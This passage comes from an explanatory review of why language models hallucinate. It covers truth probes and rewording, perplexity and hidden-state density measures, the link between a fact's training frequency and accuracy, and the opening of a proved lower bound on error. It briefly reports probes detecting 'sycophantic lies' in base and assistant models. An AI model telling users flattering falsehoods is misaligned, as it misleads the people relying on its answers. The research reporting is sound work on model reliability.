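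Some evidence suggests that truth probes detect truth rather than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared claims that people in a past era believed with claims that were false even by that era's standards. The direction separating the two groups was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. A truth probe therefore does not detect just any widely held belief. But modern writers mostly reject these old beliefs, so the probe could still be tracking what current texts assert.

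### Rewording

Haller and colleagues tested whether true and false statements remain separated when they no longer resemble familiar text. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered the words to sound like Yoda, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity. They also trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so a poor score could not result from using probes fitted only to the original wording.

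On simple statements in their original form, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. Scores fell as perplexity rose across four model families and four datasets, and they fell just as much for questions the model had answered correctly. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, showed the steepest decline, which suggests that scale may not solve the problem.

Unfamiliar wording explains only part of the loss of separation between true and false statements, though. Translation hardly changed perplexity but reduced the separation more than this would predict, and topics with more familiar text were not consistently more robust. Haller and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the changes are unnatural. If a sentence is full of typos, a low score may partly mean that the model could not identify the words.

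Probes can also fail on natural paraphrases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models trained on wrong answers. An "honesty direction" that separated hidden states almost perfectly on the original questions scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded ones. The researchers did not retrain the probe, so the result shows only that this direction depended on the wording. Still, it is a good reason to distrust near-perfect scores on a single set of questions.

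### Controls that would separate the readings

The competing explanations make different predictions for well-chosen statements. Suppose researchers train a probe only on plain, familiar facts and then apply it to the following:

| Test statement | If the probe tracks word association | If it tracks common assertion | If it tracks truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France." | True | True | True |
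| "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | False | False | True |
| A misconception that most texts repeat | True | True | False |
| A new conclusion that follows from facts the model has learned | No clear prediction | False | True |

The explanations predict the same result for the first row, which resembles much of the early data, but different results for the negated statement. The middle-layer results favour truth, or at least something that depends on the meaning of the whole sentence.

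The most informative test would be to try probes on misconceptions. Haller and colleagues' probes scored at least 0.75 on TruthfulQA, but they were trained on TruthfulQA answers and could have learned how its correct answers tend to sound. A fairer test would leave misconceptions out of the training set and match each one with a true statement to which the model assigns the same probability. To test probes on new conclusions, researchers would first have to confirm that the model can work out the answer, because a probe cannot find a result the model never computed.

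Each test should also include several natural paraphrases, with and without retraining the probe. Steering tests need a comparison with random directions of the same length, since any large enough change to the hidden states will alter the output.

### What prediction alone can produce

Many of these experiments used assistants, but results from base models suggest that post-training did not create the truth directions. Pythia developed one with no post-training. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth were better at detecting sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model (0.74) than in the assistant made from it (0.62). Post-training had moved the representations of ordinary truth and sycophantic lying further apart.

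Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether prediction favours truth when falsehood is equally common. He trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, with as many incorrect solutions as correct ones, and measured:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over every wrong solution the generator could write)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50 percent. On new problems, models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters scored between 54 and 57 percent when the errors were random, but about 50 percent when the errors all followed one consistent false rule. In a separate experiment, models did favour the truth over one false rule of a different kind. Krestnikov measured the probabilities of solutions and did not examine hidden states, but the results suggest that the training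 objective favours correct solutions because they follow a pattern a model can learn, and that a consistent falsehood can have the same advantage.

Training on prediction alone can therefore lead a model to represent true and false statements differently, contrary to the claim that the objective does not permit this. The distinction extends to new topics and, in the middle layers, to negated sentences, but it is much less reliable for multi-step problems and unfamiliar wording. It appears to follow what the training text consistently supports, which is usually true on subjects where writers make scattered mistakes but may be false where they all repeat the same one.

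## Density: what it means for a question to fall in a sparse region

The continuation view also predicts where models will fail. Ackermann and Emanuilov expect a transformer to invent details wherever its training data are sparse. But sparsity can be defined in at least three ways, and a question can fall in a dense region under one definition and a sparse region under another.

### Facts, texts and hidden states

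One way to define density is by a fact's frequency, meaning the number of training texts that state it in any wording, so "Paris is the capital of France" and "the French capital, Paris" count toward the same total.

Another option is to measure how probable a text is under the model. Multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives a number that shrinks as the text gets longer, so researchers often use perplexity instead, which averages over the tokens.

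Density can also mean closeness in embedding space, here the space of hidden states. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, averaged the final-layer hidden states over all the tokens of a text to get a single list of numbers, h. They then computed its Mahalanobis distance from the training texts:

D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

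Here μ is the average of h over the training texts, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number in h varies and how the numbers vary together. The distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training texts vary less. Suppose h contains only two numbers, which vary independently and have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A text that differs from the average by 10 in only the first number has a distance of 1, while a text that differs by 10 in only the second has a distance of 100. If the training texts follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a larger distance means a lower density.

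These measures can give different results for the same sentence. Suppose only one training text, a web page, says that a plumber called John Smith was born on 4 May 1962. The sentence "John Smith was born on 4 May 1962" is still fairly probable, and its hidden states probably lie close to those of many training texts, because the name is common and thousands of biographies contain similar sentences. If the model has not learned the date, a sentence with any other date would be about as probable, and its hidden states would be about as close to those of training texts.

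Conversely, an improbable text can state a common fact. Many texts state that Paris is the capital of France, but the same statement with typos and scrambled words is improbable. Similarly, the perplexity of Haller and colleagues' statements rose when they were altered, although the facts were as common as before.

A text can be easy to predict and still be far from the training data. A page that repeats one word a thousand times has very low perplexity, because after a few lines the next word is almost certain. Yet few training texts look like this, and the page's hidden states are probably far from theirs. Among the sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a repetitive one and a very simple one had the lowest perplexity under OLMo2-13B, and a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest.

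### A warning from image models

Some researchers hoped to use density as a safety check. A model would compute the probability density of each image, and the system would refuse to classify any image whose density was too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models gave higher density to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they had trained on.

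One of the models, Glow, needed an average of 3.46 bits per colour value to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.39 for images of house numbers. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the house numbers took about 3,300 fewer bits per image. The problem also affected PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. Averaging five Glow models did not help.

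Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by how much the images vary. The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. A simplified version of the argument uses a Gaussian model with variance σ² in each of d dimensions. If a collection has the same average as the training data but a variance of τ², then:

average log density = constant − dτ² / (2σ²)

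A smaller τ² therefore gives a higher density. With 3,072 dimensions, a collection with 20 percent less variance than the training data would gain about 307 nats of log density per image, whatever its images showed. In this model, the image with the highest density is the average of all the training images, which would look like a grey blur.

The explanation fits several other findings. Glow assigned its highest densities to images of a single colour, and shifting photographs toward grey raised their density. A version trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10, whose images vary more, than to house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues call their analysis a crude approximation, and their formula for the gap applies only to a restricted version of Glow.

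A biased coin shows why the most probable outcome can be untypical. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails. But there are so many sequences with roughly ten tails that one of them nearly always comes up, whereas 100 heads comes up about once in 38,000 attempts.

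### Whether language models do the same

Language models can fail in the same way, though not always. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a model that summarizes text, on BBC articles and tried to detect articles from other sources by the perplexity of its summaries. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity had an AUC of 0.424, worse than guessing, because their summaries tended to have lower perplexity than those of BBC articles. One common faulty summary was "All images are copyrighted". For stories from Reddit, which differ much more from BBC news, the AUC was 0.909.

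Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, found almost the same score, 0.417, for CNN and the Daily Mail. In translation, however, perplexity averaged 0.72, about as good as Mahalanobis distance. They suggest that a sentence has few good translations but an article has many good summaries, so a summarizer's predictions are uncertain even for familiar articles. This can't be the whole explanation, because both teams trained translation models on the same English–French collection, yet on computing texts perplexity scored 0.913 for Hofmann and colleagues and 0.343 for Ren and colleagues.

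Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, report a more extreme failure. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on newsgroup posts and tried to detect other kinds of text by their low probability. With the smaller Llama model, this method scored 0.008 on sentences from film reviews, meaning that the sentences almost always had a higher probability than the newsgroup posts, but 0.755 on full-length reviews. Length probably explains much of the difference, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a single sentence tends to have a higher probability than a longer newsgroup post.

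They then divided each text's probability under the original model by its probability under the fine-tuned one. This cancels much of the effect of length and simplicity, and the ratio scored at least 0.995 in all these tests. But the ratio shows only whether a text resembles the fine-tuning data, so it can't be used to tell whether the original training data contained a particular fact.

Low perplexity does not guarantee a correct answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies how transformers copy strings of zeros and ones. It proves that if a transformer can copy every opening stretch of some endless string with high confidence, it will miscopy some other long strings at nearly the same perplexity. The proof assumes that the model always picks the most probable token and encodes positions in one of the usual ways.

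Their test strings were all 0s, or all 0s except for a final 1. As the strings get longer, the model's predictions for the two become nearly identical, so it gets the final 1 wrong. This single error barely changes the average loss, just as learning a few rare facts barely lowers it. Veličković and colleagues saw the same trend, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B. A long biography with one wrong date could have a very low average loss for the same reason.

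### Distance between hidden states

Distance between hidden states is often better than perplexity for detecting unfamiliar text. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the summary's Mahalanobis distance from the training summaries scored 0.944. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reports near-perfect detection of text from other domains using a pretrained model's hidden states.

Distance also helped Ren and colleagues predict how good a summary would be. The rank correlation between low perplexity and human ratings was 0.256 for summaries of BBC articles but 0.068 for summaries of casual dialogues, so perplexity became less informative as the input became less familiar. Across all the rated sources, combining perplexity with distance raised the correlation from 0.300 to 0.422.

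However, averaging over tokens can hide what is unusual about a text. Hofmann and colleagues give an example in which each familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0). Their method, which learns how to weight the tokens, raised the score for detecting CNN and Daily Mail articles from their hidden states from 0.69 to 0.97. *Rainproof* (2022) points out that Mahalanobis distance assumes the training texts form a single cluster, but in text generation they form several.

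Texts labeled "unfamiliar" are sometimes similar to the training data. None of Ren and colleagues' measures could reliably distinguish legal texts from their translation model's training data. The legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with that data than any other test set did, and the model translated them well, so distance may have been a better guide to their familiarity than the collection's name.

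These methods are harder to apply to a general chatbot because they compare a text with a known and fairly narrow training set. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that pretraining data are enormous and usually not public. The data also include nearly every kind of text, so a question about an obscure person is usually a familiar kind of question, and a method that detects unfamiliar kinds of text may not flag it.

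### Looking for hallucinations in embedding space

Other researchers have looked for hallucinations themselves in embedding space. Marín, whose measures failed on common misconceptions, had more success with answers that invent something foreign to the subject. Marín wrote false answers by hand to 142 questions about finance, medicine and law, for example that the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, is the "Federal Department of Inflation Control". The direction from question to answer in this space separated the false answers from correct ones with a score of 0.96, and a typical direction learned from other questions worked in all three fields.

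Marín doesn't expect the same success with a wrong detail, such as a deposit insurance limit of $500,000 instead of $250,000, because the sentence is still among the plausible answers. So the method detects inventions that change the subject, but many hallucinations, including made-up birthdays, don't change the subject. The score of 0.96 may also be too high. Marín wrote the false answers and a Claude model wrote the correct ones, so the measure could partly be detecting who wrote an answer. Marín raises a similar concern about benchmarks whose false answers come from models instructed to fabricate.

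Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tested the idea of a sparse region more directly, using the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters. There were 15 prompts for each of three expected failures:

| Expected failure | Example prompt | Predicted position of the generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, because the context is weak | "It is" | Near the centre of the space, with short vectors |
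| Commitment to the wrong meaning | "She picked up the bat and" | Firmly inside one cluster of words |
| Coverage gap | "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" | Far from every cluster |

The model generated 60 tokens from each prompt, and Korun repeated the experiment 20 times. Only 29.5 percent of the tokens fell in the predicted zone when Korun used their input embeddings, and 18.5 percent when he used hidden states. Weak and ambiguous prompts were practically indistinguishable.

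The coverage-gap prompts did differ in vector length. Their tokens had longer input embeddings on average (3.22, against 3.11 for both other groups), and the difference from the ambiguous prompts was statistically significant in 18 of the 20 runs. Their hidden states were shorter in 19 runs, but the difference was significant in at most four. Korun had predicted signals in the hidden states and none in the input embeddings.

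Korun attributes the longer input embeddings to rarer words, which we would expect after a prompt about xenoplasmic refractometry. Longer embeddings do not show that a fact is missing. A prompt about John Smith's birthday would lead to ordinary words and an ordinary date. The experiment also relies on the prompts to produce the intended failures, but a continuation of "It is" need not be false. One of the experiment's most useful results is that treating the 60 tokens from one prompt as independent observations exaggerated the apparent effects by a factor of 4 to 16.

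The link between sparse data and hallucination has clearer support outside language. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model to predict video of games and simulated robots from the actions taken. They measured density directly, by counting how often an object had been at each position in the training data. Signs of hallucination were concentrated at positions objects had rarely occupied, and sampling the training tasks more evenly reduced them. For a question about a birthday, the closest equivalent to these counts is how often the fact appears in the training data.

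### Familiar concepts in meaningless input

If transformers fill gaps with familiar patterns, then meaningless input should still activate familiar concepts. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, tested this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of directions from a large set:

hidden state ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

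Training keeps most of the weights f at zero. Many of the directions d correspond to recognizable concepts, such as a kind of animal, so the nonzero weights show which concepts are active in the model.

They gave 1.3 million images of random noise to CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, and trained autoencoders only on its hidden states for those images. They then found which of 50,000 ordinary photographs most strongly activated each direction the autoencoders had learned. For many directions, the top 16 photographs showed closely related things. Adding some of these directions to the hidden states of unrelated photographs made CLIP classify all 32 photographs in a test batch as the matching concept.

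Pythia-160M, a small base model, had more active concepts the more finely its input text was shuffled. When single words were shuffled, the increase peaked at 81 extra concepts in layer 9. Shuffling small patches of images had a similar effect in CLIP, with a peak of 38 extra concepts.

The last experiment connected active concepts to false output. Gemma 2B-IT, a small assistant model, summarized 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary for claims the article did not support. The concepts active in layer 11 while Gemma processed an article predicted 27 percent of the variation in these scores. Suresh and colleagues then switched off the ten concepts most associated with hallucination. In the quarter of summaries with the worst scores, the average fell from 0.91 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is the most hallucinated. Some of that fall could be chance, because the researchers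 chose these summaries for their bad scores and Gemma's summaries may vary from one attempt to the next.

These results support the idea that transformers apply familiar patterns to input that doesn't contain them. The noise experiment is the clearest evidence, since random pixels contain no animals. The shuffled text is harder to interpret because its words keep their meanings, and a jumble of them may suggest more topics than an orderly passage does. The autoencoders had also trained on ordinary text, so they may need more directions to approximate unusual hidden states.

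The same tendency can appear in a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues asked MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States. It wrote that 30 of the 50 states have them, worked out that this is 60 percent, calculated 60 percent of 50, and answered 30.

None of this shows that a rarely stated fact affects a model the way noise does. A question about John Smith's birthday is orderly text, and the articles Gemma summarized contained the information it needed. But the shuffling experiment is evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer cannot register a gap, at least for gaps in the structure of the input. More concepts were active when the input was more disordered, so the hidden states differed, whether or not the model can use that difference.

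## Frequency: how often a fact appears in training and how often models get it right

Counting the training documents that state a given fact is hard because training collections run to hundreds of gigabytes and writers put the same fact in different words. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) approximated this count using software that matches names in a text to entries in a database. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The "long tail" in their title refers to the many facts that each appear rarely.

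The shortcut is rough, because when the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent contained the answer and another 27 percent contained something relevant. Accuracy still depended strongly on the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both names, and more than 55 percent when around 10,000 did. The number of documents that mention Dante, or that mention Florence, also predicted accuracy, except for pairs that appear together in fewer than five documents. Apparently it is not enough for both names to be common in the training text if they seldom appear together.

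Other early studies used fame as a stand-in for frequency. For *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of questions about 16 kinds of facts. They drew the facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, so that the questions covered obscure subjects as well as famous ones, and measured fame by Wikipedia page views. Models did better on the famous subjects. *CoLoTa* (2025) reports that the *Head-to-Tail* study by Sun and colleagues also found that models are worse at memorizing facts from the long tail.

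### Counts for newer models

These models are now several generations old. Leading developers don't publish their training data, so the recent counts come from open models, most of them small. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 models of up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia, after labelling the people, places and things each passage mentions. The labels include indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, which a search for the name would miss. They compared their models with others of similar size on PopQA:

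| Model | Correct on all questions | Correct where subject and answer often appear together |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |

The overall scores are low because most PopQA questions are about rare facts. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views did.

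*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined six saved copies of an OLMo model from different points in its training. Each tenfold increase in a fact's frequency raised the chance of a correct answer by roughly the same amount. This pattern held across languages, appeared early in training and grew stronger. In *NanoKnow* (2026), nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. Giving the model a relevant text weakened the dependence on frequency.

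### Rarity or difficulty

Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues let people read a relevant text before answering, and these people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. The rare questions were therefore probably not badly worded. But the test shows only that the answers were easy to find in a text, not that they were easy to remember.

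A better test is to change the training data. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a collection of web pages, then trained another without any of the documents they had counted for a sample of questions, 100 from each range of frequency. The deletions removed about 30 percent of the collection. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents and hardly changed on those with few, which both models mostly got wrong. So the documents do produce the correct answers. But because the researchers deleted all the documents for each sampled question, the test doesn't show how accuracy grows as documents are added.

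Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, closed most of that gap by using invented facts. They trained a small transformer on biographies of imaginary people, giving each a random birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and home city. In one experiment with about 128,000 people, 8,000 appeared eight times as often as the rest. From the length of training, this works out at about 89 biographies for each of the 8,000 and 11 for each of the others. After training, the model was correct about the 8,000 but only about 50 percent accurate on the rest. Because the attributes were random, facts about the rare people were no harder to learn, so frequency alone accounts for the difference.

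### Why wording matters

Repetition doesn't always help, though. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran similar experiments with 100,000 invented people. When each person had a single biography, repeated hundreds of times, the models could recite the biographies almost perfectly. The researchers then trained them further on questions and answers about half the people, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?", and asked the same kinds of question about the other half. The models got only 9.7 percent right. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 percent. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 repetitions of the same biography made up for the missing variety.

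Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In models trained on one biography per person, a probe could not read a person's employer from the hidden states until just before the employer's name was due. These models had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding sentences about the birth date, university and so on. A question supplies only the person's name, without the details these models relied on. In models trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, a probe could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them, which shows that these models had connected the facts to the name.

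Raw counts can therefore mislead. A model may learn less from a press release that a thousand websites copy word for word than from a handful of independent reports. Variety elsewhere in the data can also help a model recall a fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the models also answered questions about the others more accurately, presumably because they had learned to store facts with names in general.

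Experiments with ordinary text support the same conclusion but are less conclusive. For facts that appeared in more than 1,000 passages, Gottesman and colleagues' largest model answered correctly more often when the passages had named both subject and answer outright, instead of using phrases such as "he" or "the 47th president". This is a correlation, and they suggest testing it by rewriting the passages. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) used rewriting to train a 7-billion-parameter model on several versions of the same material, including textbooks, blog posts and questions with answers. Eleven programs took turns writing these versions. The trained model did better when a program had written more text (a correlation of 0.68), but the program's own knowledge of the subject made little difference.

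### When hallucinations appear

Zucchet and colleagues also followed their model through training and found three phases. At first, the model learned only which answers were possible. Where an employer came next, for example, it spread its probability over the 500 companies in the data, whoever the biography was about. Its loss then plateaued, for longer when there were more people to learn about. The model began to learn facts about individuals only after this plateau.

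The plateau appears to be the time the model needs to learn the attention patterns that bring information from a person's name to the position where it predicts their employer. When the researchers trained a new model but gave it the attention weights of one that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

They then tested the model on 16,000 people who did not appear in its training data. Before the model had learned anything about individuals, it gave every company about the same chance of being an unseen person's employer, which was the best prediction possible. As it began to learn about the people in its training data, it also began to hallucinate, assigning particular employers to unseen people with too much confidence. It was still less confident about them than about people it had seen, so its confidence gave some indication of whether a person had been in the training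 data.

The training data may have encouraged the false confidence. Every name in it appeared repeatedly with the same attributes, so the loss never penalized the model for treating an unfamiliar name like a familiar one. Ordinary text constantly introduces new names, and it is unclear whether hallucinations would appear as abruptly in a model trained on it.

When Zucchet and colleagues trained the finished model on people missing from its original training data, it lost much of what it had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps, well before it had learned much about the new ones. Further training on rare people already in its training data was safer and raised accuracy on them from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

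### How much a model can hold

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so its size limits how much it can know. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit in bits. A choice among n equally likely options takes log2 n bits. Each of their invented people had one of 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. Knowing one person therefore takes:

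log2(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

Their models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter if they met each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if they met it 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold 200 million bits, enough for about 4.2 million people. The same calculation for their other conditions gives:

| Training | Bits per parameter | People a 100-million-parameter model can hold |
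|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 4.2 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 2.1 million |
| 100 exposures, with seven eighths of the text about other people | 0.05 | 105,000 |
| The same, with a marker before each useful text | 0.5 | 1.05 million |

(Storing the names as well would lower these numbers by about 10 to 20 percent.)

In the last two conditions, the other text described people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared and few of whom appeared twice. The useful facts appeared as often as before, but the model's capacity for them fell by a factor of 20. When the other text repeated the same 1,000 people, the capacity did not fall. How well a model learns a fact it sees 100 times can therefore depend heavily on the rest of its training text. The marker, which works like a web address at the top of a page, reduced the loss because the model learned which kind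 of text was worth remembering.

The same arithmetic applies to Zucchet and colleagues' model. The people in their data had slightly more varied attributes, worth about 59 bits per person, so the 64,000 people in the standard experiment amount to about 3.8 million bits. At 1 bit per parameter, the model's 44 million parameters could hold more than ten times as much, yet it still invented employers for people who were not in its training data. Each person in the data appeared only about 32 times, so the model's usable capacity may have been lower, but a shortage of space is unlikely to explain those hallucinations.

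Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store everything in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined, so capacity doesn't seem to be the obstacle for these works. But each fact would have to appear about 1,000 times in training, and most facts in the long tail appear far less often.

### What size adds

Larger models correctly answer more questions about rare facts. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 93 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). Li has also long asked new models about a hacking contest run by students at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed nineteen of them.

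Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size. Li estimates the gain at 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have been 1.29 points a month if factual knowledge had improved as fast as reasoning, where ability per parameter has doubled every three and a half months. At that rate, ability per parameter would grow tenfold in a little under a year, so these numbers also imply that a tenfold increase in size adds about 15 points. Li argues that a better method can compress a skill, but a model has to store the fact that the contest began in 2014, because that date can't be inferred from general knowledge.

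The relation between size and accuracy may look neater than it is because of how Li selected the questions. He tested them on several reference models and dropped any that a stronger model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which removed some of the cases in which size didn't help.

Gottesman and colleagues found something that seems to conflict with this. In their models, greater size improved accuracy on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but had little effect on rarer ones. Li's description of the separate tiers can reconcile the two results. Within one tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

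accuracy = L / (1 + exp(−k(log N − m)))

Here N is the number of parameters, L is the highest accuracy the tier allows, k is the curve's steepness, and m is the value of log N at which accuracy reaches half of L. For an obscure tier, m is large, so a small model can grow several times larger and still be on the flat part of the curve. Gottesman and colleagues' largest model had a billion parameters, which may have been too few for size to help with rare facts.

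Larger models could do better because they have more room to store facts or because they need fewer repetitions to learn them. Li cites a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues in which models with 7 billion parameters learned facts more effectively than models with 1 billion, which favours the second explanation. Both explanations could be true, however, since the web contains many more facts than Wikipedia.

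In either case, making models larger is an inefficient way to improve their accuracy on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and calculated that a model would need about 10^18 parameters to match people on questions about rare facts, hundreds of thousands of times the size of the largest model Li tested. (Their introduction gives a lower figure, 10^15.) An extrapolation that long shows little more than that accuracy rises slowly with size. More text of the same kind may not help much, because facts that are rare in one large collection tend to be rare in the others. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their review of this research, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that scaling has improved average performance while failures on rare knowledge persist.

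### Errors where data are plentiful

Dense coverage in the training data is not enough for truth, because it can itself cause errors. In "knowledge overshadowing", a common association overrides a rarer one that is correct. For instance, a model asked for the mayor of Paris, Texas, might name the mayor of the French capital. Li describes a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues that proposes a law for this, in which the hallucination rate rises with the logarithm of the dominant knowledge's popularity. If this law holds, adding more text about the French capital would make the mistake about Texas more likely.

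Gottesman and colleagues measured a related effect by contradicting facts in the prompt. They gave their model texts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it continued with "Rome". Early in training, it usually did. Later, it was less likely to do so when the original pair, such as France and Paris, was common in its training data than when the pair was rare. Sticking to the training data gives the true answer in this example, but it would give a false one if the prompt correctly reported that a famous company had changed its chief executive.

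A more controlled experiment replaces facts with links between points in a network. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, trained small transformers to find paths through the network. Each prompt listed some of the network's links, and the model was supposed to use only those. Early in training, it often used links that existed in the full network but were missing from the prompt. A model trained on only 0.1 percent of the available examples never stopped doing this, even though its loss kept falling.

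Dai and colleagues also found that, as training continued, the model began to skip steps when it had to find paths from memory. If David leads to John and John leads to Kim, it might go straight from David to Kim. They attribute this to the model compressing paths it had often followed into shortcuts. The wrong answers also increasingly included the points with the most outgoing links. Sparse data can't easily explain these errors, because the training set contained nearly all the possible paths. But the networks of linked points were artificial, and it is uncertain how much hallucination in ordinary models arises this way.

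The "reversal curse" is less of an exception to the effect of frequency than it appears, because a fact can be common in one direction and nearly absent in the other. A model may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name her famous son. Many texts begin with the actor and go on to his mother, but few begin with her. *Physics of Language Models* suggests a mechanism, since its models stored facts with the name that came first. A model that stores the mother's name with the actor's may therefore not store his name with hers. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) links such asymmetries to how often each name appears in the training data, based mainly on tests of OLMo 2 models. Allen-Zhu and Li mention other work in which rewriting the data made reversed questions easier to answer.

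These counts don't show whether the documents agree with each other. Kandpal and colleagues' method would count a page about Dante's exile from Florence as support for the fact that he was born there. On subjects where writers repeat a misconception, more documents can mean more errors, as TruthfulQA showed. Invented biographies avoid this problem because they are all consistent with each other, so the curves measured with them are a best case.

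### Correct answers that no text states

Models also answer questions correctly when the training data don't contain the answer. The Othello model predicted legal moves after an opening that researchers had removed from its data, and the proofs of 2026 were new to everyone. In Dai and colleagues' path-finding experiment, a model trained on enough examples learned to find valid paths that were not part of any path in its training data. In each case, the model could work out the answer from regularities that appeared many times in the data.

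Li left out questions that a model could answer by rule, such as arithmetic on years or the systematic names of chemical elements, because they would have measured reasoning instead of memory. When he asked about a computer scientist's field, he also required the model to name a real paper, system, colleague or employer, because a plausible field is easy to guess.

Such guesses probably inflate accuracy on rare facts in other studies. A model that names Poland as the birthplace of anyone with a Polish name will often be right, but it will sound just as confident when it is wrong about a Pole born in Chicago.

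How much frequency matters depends on whether a model can work out the answer from other things it has learned. A model that has learned to add needs few examples of a particular sum, but no rule will produce a stranger's birthday. For arbitrary facts like that, a model depends entirely on its training data. The hardest to learn are those that appear there only once, and Kalai and colleagues have proved a lower bound on the error for these facts.

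## Facts seen once: the proved lower bounds on error

No collection of text states every birthday, so a model trained by prediction has to be wrong about some of them. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error rate, first in a 2025 preprint and then in *Nature* in 2026. Their proof starts by comparing writing a true statement with recognizing one.

### From writing to judging

Take a finite set of plausible texts. Some of them, V, are valid, and the rest, E, contain an error. The training texts come from a distribution p that never produces an error, and p̂ is the distribution of the trained model. The model's error rate is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E:

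err = p̂(E)

Kalai and colleagues then define a classification problem called "is it valid?". Toss a coin. On heads, draw a text from p. On tails, pick one of the errors, with equal chances for each. A classifier sees the text and has to say whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it gives every text x a probability. We count x as accepted if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as rejected otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of texts that the model misclassifies in this way, then:

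err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

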